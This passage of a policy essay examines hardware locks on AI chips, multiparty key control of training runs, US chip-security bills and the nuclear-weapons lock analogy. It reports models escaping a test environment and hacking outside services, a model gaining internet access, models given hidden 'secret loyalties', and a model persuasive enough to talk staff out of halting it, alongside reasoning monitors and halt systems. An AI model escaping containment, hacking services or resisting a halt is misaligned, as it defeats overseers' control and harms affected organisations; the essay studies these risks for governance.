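The signing is probably the easiest part, since cryptographers have known for decades how to require several signatures. The lock also needs chips that won't run an unsigned job, and a way to detect a large job that someone has split into many small ones. FlexHEG devices could in principle do both by comparing their records. Ansari lists other unsettled questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one doesn't answer.

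### Controls run by the data center operator

Data center operators can control what happens on their own machines without new chips. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, routinely suspend customers who break their rules. These customers never have the chips, so there is no lock to bypass. But a customer can move to a cloud company in a less strict country, and an organization with its own data center doesn't depend on a cloud company.

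In 2026, AI models themselves became an adversary that operators had to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. When it announced the pause in August, it was still holding off on its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

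It paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company now also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This matters because a fast model could do some damage in 35 seconds if it could reach the internet.

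A person or another program must first notice that a halt is necessary. OpenAI monitors the step-by-step reasoning its models write out as they work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Monitoring therefore adds much more overhead than Petrie's blocks would, but it can catch a model misbehaving in an authorized job, which a license check cannot.

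OpenAI's halt system is much faster than an operating license, and it is already in use. However, it covers only OpenAI's own jobs, so it would not stop a thief who copied a model and ran it elsewhere. OpenAI also decides when to use it, so it puts no limit on the company's management.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-level scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" means a working system or functional prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to a product. The ratings are based on published work, so they could miss chip companies' secret projects.

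| Control | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company refuses service | Currently deployable | In wide use |
| Halt system run by the operator | Not rated separately | In use at OpenAI |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term | Nvidia offers location software |
| License using existing chip security | Near-term | Designs, and similar commercial products |
| Embedded off-switch | Requires R&D | Design only |
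| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Design only |
| Limit on connections, built into the chip | Speculative | Concept only |
| Approval from several parties | Speculative | Concept only |

The location software has advanced since April. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, a service that monitors the condition of an owner's chips and can also indicate which country they are in. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026, free, for three generations of Nvidia's data center chips.

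The locks would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into the chip, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If the work had started when Ansari published the ratings, the locks would be widespread five and a half to eight years later, between late 2031 and early 2034. AI tools may shorten development, but data centers would still be full of older chips without locks.

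Waiting could also make locks harder to require. Only a few companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, can make the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could require locks on nearly all of them. Ansari expects advanced chipmaking to become less concentrated, perhaps in about the time it would take to develop the locks.

### Chip-security bills in Congress

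The US Congress is close to requiring security measures that would track exported AI chips but not lock them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, targets smugglers who take American chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the problem on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

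Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the measure for the House defense bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the secretary of commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips for data centers. The mechanism must make it possible to check whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be an inspection, a statement from a reliable company that it still has all its chips, or a location check by "ping".

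In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't easily make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

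The amendment also specifies that it does not direct the secretary to require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The secretary would therefore have no duty to require a kill switch. It is less clear that the secretary would be forbidden to require one, but it is hard to see Congress accepting one under this wording. The amendment would not apply to chips in the United States, so it would place no control on American AI companies at home.

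Inspections may also be weaker than they sound. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that an earlier committee version of the bill called for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Someone who knows when inspectors are coming can move evidence beforehand. Huizenga's amendment has the same wording. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Under the amendment, the secretary would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so they might not arrive until about four years after the bill becomes law.

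By July, Senate leaders were planning to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to their own defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks' office. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three bills.

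The bills' prospects improved on December 3, when Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed to go into the final defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the bill. As of December 4, the final text had not come out.

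A separate effort, an "AI Kill Switch" bill, may come closer to a real lock. Lawmakers were working on the bill in August, after security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### Why chipmakers object to off-switches

Chipmakers resisted even the tracking requirement at first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) later quoted Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, as recalling that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing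 in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that at the end of November, a few days before Huang's testimony, the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where its chips are. Those providers will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. A smuggler who buys chips through a middleman can choose not to install the software, but if chips disappear from a provider's reports, investigators at least have a lead.

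When Nvidia introduced its location software, it confirmed that the software had no kill switch, according to Wccftech. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, had argued that hackers and hostile governments could take over a built-in kill switch, and that such switches would damage trust in American technology.

The danger of a takeover is real, and Petrie partly acknowledges it by making protection against misuse of the blocks a design goal. The objection is strongest against a secret switch or one with a single key. A public design that needed signatures from several keyholders would be much harder for a hacker to take over.

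Trust is a harder problem. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many governments would not accept chips that another country could turn off. Splitting the key among several governments would reassure those that held a part. Buyers in other countries would still need those governments' permission, and might prefer a slower chip without a lock.

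## Matching compute locks to their adversaries

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute locks with PALs in its discussion of multiparty control of large training runs. It admits that such control might look drastic and offers PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals in order to unlock nuclear weapons". Later writers have repeated the comparison. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), for example, uses it in arguing that no government, company or regulator should be able to switch off chips on its own.

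### What PALs are a precedent for

The description fits the early PALs that split the code between two custodians. But both custodians were Americans under the same command and would have entered their halves on the same order. Their job was to check that the order was genuine, not to judge whether it was wise. Today the crew receives the unlock code in the launch order. Splitting a code protects against one unstable or disloyal person at the weapon, but it doesn't constrain the headquarters that issues the code.

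*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to attack them, makes a similar point in a footnote. PALs limit what an individual can do with a weapon, but not what the whole military can do. The paper still treats them as some evidence that a state can credibly lock its own weapons.

American PALs moved power toward the president and away from allies, crews and commanders. That makes them a good precedent for an operating license, where one authority holds the key and everyone else needs its permission. They are a poor precedent for multiparty control, which is supposed to divide power so that parties with different interests can refuse.

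Nuclear history has closer precedents for shared control. One is the two-key system for the Thor missiles in Britain. Congress disliked it because it provided only joint custody, which is what a multiparty lock is meant to provide. The Soviet "preliminary command" is another, if Podvig is right that the leader could not give it alone.

The cryptography is also better than split knowledge, because someone who knows half of a split code has far less left to guess. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, describes threshold signing, which divides a private key among several parties so that a set number of them must take part in each signature. Nobody ever assembles the whole key, so there is no complete copy to steal. But these methods rely on the parties not colluding, which no cryptography can check.

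### Companies, armed groups and governments

Calling a lock "tamper-proof" means little without specifying who might tamper with it. Wiesner recognized this in 1962, when he sorted the purposes of a PAL into four objectives of increasing difficulty. Ansari similarly sorts the adversaries of compute locks into three tiers.

The lowest tier is a commercial company that wants to avoid license fees or reporting rules. It would mostly attack the software, by altering a chip's firmware or exploiting a mistake in the license check. Chips that run only firmware signed by the manufacturer already make this difficult. The company could more easily disguise its work. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 smaller jobs. Signed firmware would not reveal this, and cloud companies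 would have to compare their records to notice.

The middle tier is a well-funded group in a country that tolerates it. Such a group has physical access to the chips, so it can measure their power use to work out secrets, or disturb the voltage during a license check so that the chip accepts a bad license. Ansari suspects that Petrie's security blocks are too small to include good defenses against these attacks. That seems fixable, since blocks three times the size would still take up only about 1.5 percent of an H100, although they would be harder to design. Some of Petrie's blocks contain no secret worth stealing, so the voltage attack is the greater worry.

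Governments make up the top tier. Their laboratories can cut open a chip and rewire its circuits, but Ansari thinks even a very capable state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one. A state would do better to plant a flaw during design, packaging or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

Ansari concludes that a lock does not have to be unbreakable. Breaking it should cost companies and armed groups more than complying. If a government tampers with it, the tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals and cameras in roughly this way to monitor nuclear material.

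This standard would be far too low for a PAL, since a thief needs to open only one bomb, and evidence of tampering found after it explodes would come too late. It makes more sense for chips because a leading training run takes thousands of them and lasts for months, so inspectors might find the evidence before the run is over. But a government that has decided to break an agreement may not let inspectors in.

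### A company's leaders and a head of government

All three tiers describe someone who attacks the lock from outside. Two further adversaries, the leadership of an AI company and a head of government, might not have to attack it, because they can give orders to the people who operate it.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how people might secretly corrupt AI models, describes foreign states as the most likely culprits but also raises concerns about executives. Senior leaders can often override security controls and find a plausible reason for unusual access. If their company suddenly pulled far ahead, they might be tempted to give a model a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve particular people.

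The same few people might then try to take over a government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, whereas a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if AI systems ran much of the military, a power grab could come from a foreign enemy, the companies that built the systems, or an incumbent government (a "self-coup").

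No actual case has tested these arguments. But nuclear history gives some reason to take them seriously, because the last protection against a bad order has often been a person who might refuse it, like the Soviet commanders during the 1991 coup. If AI systems did the commanders' work, whether they refused would depend on their training.

A compute lock with one keyholder does not help against either adversary. If the company holds the key, the lock does not restrain the company's management. If a regulator who answers to the president holds it, the lock restrains everyone except the president, as a PAL does. This arrangement would also give the president a new power, because the regulator could refuse licenses to companies the president disliked.

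Even if several institutions each held part of the key, an executive could still give a model secret loyalties by slipping corrupted data into a run that every keyholder had approved in good faith. Sandia's specialists had a similar problem with a routine that James Gosler had hidden. Keyholders would need independent tests of the finished model as well as a say over whether training begins.

### An example with five keyholders

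Suppose a training run above a certain size needs approval from three of five keyholders. Two keyholders work for the company that wants the run, two are government officials, and one is a judge.

A thief who steals one or two keys cannot start a run. The company and the government each have only two keys, so neither can start a run alone. Nor can either block one alone, because the other three keyholders can approve it.

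This arrangement protects less than it seems to, though. A chief executive who controls both company keys needs only one official or the judge. A head of government who controls both officials needs only the judge or one company employee, and could pressure the company by threatening its contracts. If the company and the government agree, they have four keys between them and don't need the judge. Four of the ten possible groups of three keyholders exclude the judge.

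Requiring more signatures seems like the natural fix, but each extra one makes it more likely that somebody is ill, traveling or unreachable. If each keyholder is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chances are:

P(all five available) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

P(at least three available) = 0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.999

The table compares these two rules with two others.

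| Signatures required | Can the company and the government go ahead without the judge? | Who can block a run alone? | Chance that enough keyholders are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | Yes | Nobody | 99.9% |
| Any four | Yes | The company or the government, by withholding both its keys | 97.7% |
| All five | No | Every keyholder | 77.4% |
| At least one from each institution | No | The company, the government or the judge | 94.5% |

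Requiring four signatures is a bad compromise because the company and the government can each veto a request, yet together they can still bypass the judge. Requiring all five prevents that bypass, but more than one request in five would stall at first because a keyholder was unavailable, even if nobody objected. Requiring one signature from each institution also prevents the bypass, and requests stall much less often. Most of the remaining delay comes from having only one judge. If a second judge could sign instead, enough keyholders would be available 99.3 percent of the time.

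If the company and the government cannot go ahead without the judge, the judge has a veto, whatever numbers the designers choose. They therefore have to decide whether they fear a deal between the company and the government more than a judge who refuses for bad reasons.

Absent keyholders are probably a smaller problem than keyholders who refuse to sign. A company plans a large training run long in advance and, unlike a president facing a missile attack, can wait a day for a signature. If each keyholder had two days to sign, and absences on the two days were independent, all five would be able to sign 98.8 percent of the time. A keyholder who deliberately refuses on the first day can refuse again on the second.

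Assuming that keyholders act independently does more harm on the other side of the calculation. Two employees of one company have the same boss, and two officials may have the same minister. If each pair always votes together, the five keys amount to three votes, any two of which are enough. Adding more company or government keyholders would not change that. Choosing people whom neither a chief executive nor a head of government can dismiss would help more. This is the reason for including a judge, although a leader planning a self-coup might start by replacing the judges.

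Testers of such a lock should therefore try to corrupt or deceive the keyholders as well as attack the chips. Testing only the hardware, as Sandia did, would miss the main weakness of a lock with several keyholders.

### Chips are in daily use

A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its entire service life and still deter an attack, but an AI chip is useful only while it runs. Most of what AI chips run is ordinary commercial work, so a lock that failed shut would start costing people money immediately. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10 percent of American GDP, though this overstates what a compute lock could disrupt because most of the digital economy does not depend on AI chips.

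This is a good reason to lock as little as possible. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls. They consider multiparty control of large runs speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

Even with few requests, the keyholders would have a harder job than a missile crew, which compares codes and does not need to know why the president wants to use a weapon. Keyholders would have to judge whether a run was safe, which means learning details that the company wants to keep secret. Each of them could then leak those details to a competitor or a foreign government. Cryptographic proofs might one day let a company show that a run meets certain conditions without revealing the rest, but Sastry and colleagues say this needs more research.

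Some legitimate users, including armed forces and factories, also keep their computers off the internet. Gomes points out that a chip can check a license offline, and that someone can deliver the next license by hand. He also proposes that a chip that misses a check-in should lose some of its capabilities instead of shutting down. That would let a factory with a broken connection keep using its chips in a limited way, but a smuggler could do the same.

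### Trained models can leave the locked chips

A PAL protects the weapon itself, while a compute lock protects the chips used to train a model, which is a file. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who gets its weights (the numbers that make it up) can copy them to chips that have no lock. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), this has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who steals the plans for a bomb still has to find plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone who steals a model needs only enough ordinary chips to run it, which takes far less computing power than training it.

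Many developers publish their models' weights, so nobody has to steal them. Gomes notes that free software now runs compressed versions of such models on consumer hardware. Published models can also be fine-tuned, which means trained further for a particular purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that this typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used in the original training. A lock that applied only to very large training runs would not cover fine-tuning.

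A model also does not have to run in one place. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks that split a single request among machines that are in several countries and whose owners do not know or trust one another. It suggests controls on the chips as the fallback for such cases, but these help only where the chips have them.

Gomes accepts that existing chips would remain unlocked for years. He compares the transition to the phaseouts of leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals, which also took years but worked. The comparison is a little generous, because old chips can train more capable models as algorithms improve, whereas nothing similar makes old cars pollute more. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still need the most computing power, so a lock could continue to cover the leaders. That helps if the danger comes from whoever is ahead, but much less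 if it comes from any model above a fixed level of ability.

Training may also spread across many small clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if developers learned to train dangerous models this way, with each cluster below the size that anyone monitors. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller ones, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Monitoring smaller clusters would mean monitoring many more people who have done nothing wrong, and skilled developers might be able to hide the traffic. According to Ansari, the machines that trained one model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

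A compute lock is therefore most useful before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, keeping its weights secret matters at least as much as locking the chips, and a lock does little to help with that.

### A halt can be reversed

Compute is much easier to lock than a weapon in one respect. If a keyholder wrongly stops a training run, the company can restart it from the last saved version, but a crew that cannot unlock its weapon during a war may not get another chance to use it. The "always" half of the always/never rule is therefore much weaker for compute, and designers can make a run easy to stop and hard to start.

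*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out rules of this kind for a hypothetical American government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected extreme and imminent danger. They might then have an hour to justify the halt to internal reviewers, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. But the project would need a supermajority of its board to pass certain checkpoints, such as starting a run or first using a model internally. Less risky decisions that the board could later reverse would need only a simple majority.

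One designated person would carry out the halts. That person would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it, a risk that PAL designers did not have to consider.

The same approach would suit the example with five keyholders, so that any one could stop a run and three would have to agree to restart it. If each keyholder ordered one mistaken halt a year, and each halt lasted a day, the company would lose five days, or about 1.4 percent of the year. That loss is tolerable for a training run, but it may not be for a model that hospitals or emergency services depend on, since restarting the chips does not undo the harm to a patient. Stopping a service like that should probably require more than one keyholder to agree.

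### Would shared keys give too much power to a few?

Sastry and colleagues explain that multiparty control can be seen as a way to spread power or to concentrate it. It stops any one party from starting a dangerous run, but gives each party with a veto enormous power over new technology. They point out that well-meant vetoes have often blocked desirable projects in other fields. Belfield (2024), who favors multiparty control, calls it "akin to distributing a veto" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

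A three-of-five rule isn't a complete answer, because it avoids vetoes only by letting the company and the government act together. Gomes also proposes a tamper-evident log of every decision, formal seats for civil society groups, and rules that expire unless someone renews them. The log can't prevent a bad refusal, but it makes favoritism easier to prove. Expiry dates may be the most useful safeguard, given a warning Gomes cites that governments tend to find new uses for controls like these, such as shutting down activity they find inconvenient.

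Which company gets the keys also matters. In the example, the company's keyholders vote only on its own runs. If the leading AI companies held keys for the whole industry, they could use safety as a reason to hold back their competitors.

Veto power over the few largest training runs seems acceptable if it has a narrow scope and an expiry date. The objection to veto power is much stronger for a lock on all AI chips, where a refusal could put an ordinary company out of business.

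### Would the locks invite attack?

A switch that can stop thousands of chips is an attractive target for hostile states and criminals. Sastry and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers did not intend, might also try to use it. Sandia raised much the same concern about coded weapons in 1961.

Dividing the key makes it harder for an attacker to start a run, but letting any keyholder halt a run makes sabotage easier, since one stolen key is enough to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse sees the same danger from insiders and suggests an alternative in which staff could only request a halt, and reviewers would have to consider the request quickly. This would protect better against sabotage, but halting a run in a real emergency would take longer.

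A better compromise may be to limit how much one key can stop. A single keyholder might be able to halt one run for an hour, while halting it for longer or halting a whole data center would need several signatures. An attacker with one key could then cause only a minor disruption. This works only if each chip or data center enforces the limits itself, because an attacker who took over a central system could ignore any limits enforced there.

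### Would foreign buyers accept them?

According to Gomes, Lennart Heim, one of Sastry's coauthors, warns that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. Belfield expects resentment from large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He compares this to the common complaint that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not.

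Belfield replies that export rules already divide the world this way. A country that cannot buy the best chips might prefer locked ones to none, and the seller would have less reason to refuse, because a smuggled chip would be useless without approval. This argument is persuasive for countries that are now cut off, but not for allies who can already buy unlocked chips, since for them a lock would only add a restriction.

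Exporters could offer those allies a share of the key. Gomes also suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could check compliance, so that chip-making countries would not do all the checking. Ansari points out that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. The IAEA is only a partial model, because it works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their reactors.

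A share of the key would not rule out a hidden switch, which Pakistani officials feared in American PALs. To rule one out, buyers would need a public design and the right to inspect chips. A share would not guarantee their supply of computing power either. Under a three-of-five rule, a country with one key would still need two other keyholders to approve its training runs. It could be certain of approval only if it could approve them alone, and then the lock would no longer restrain it.
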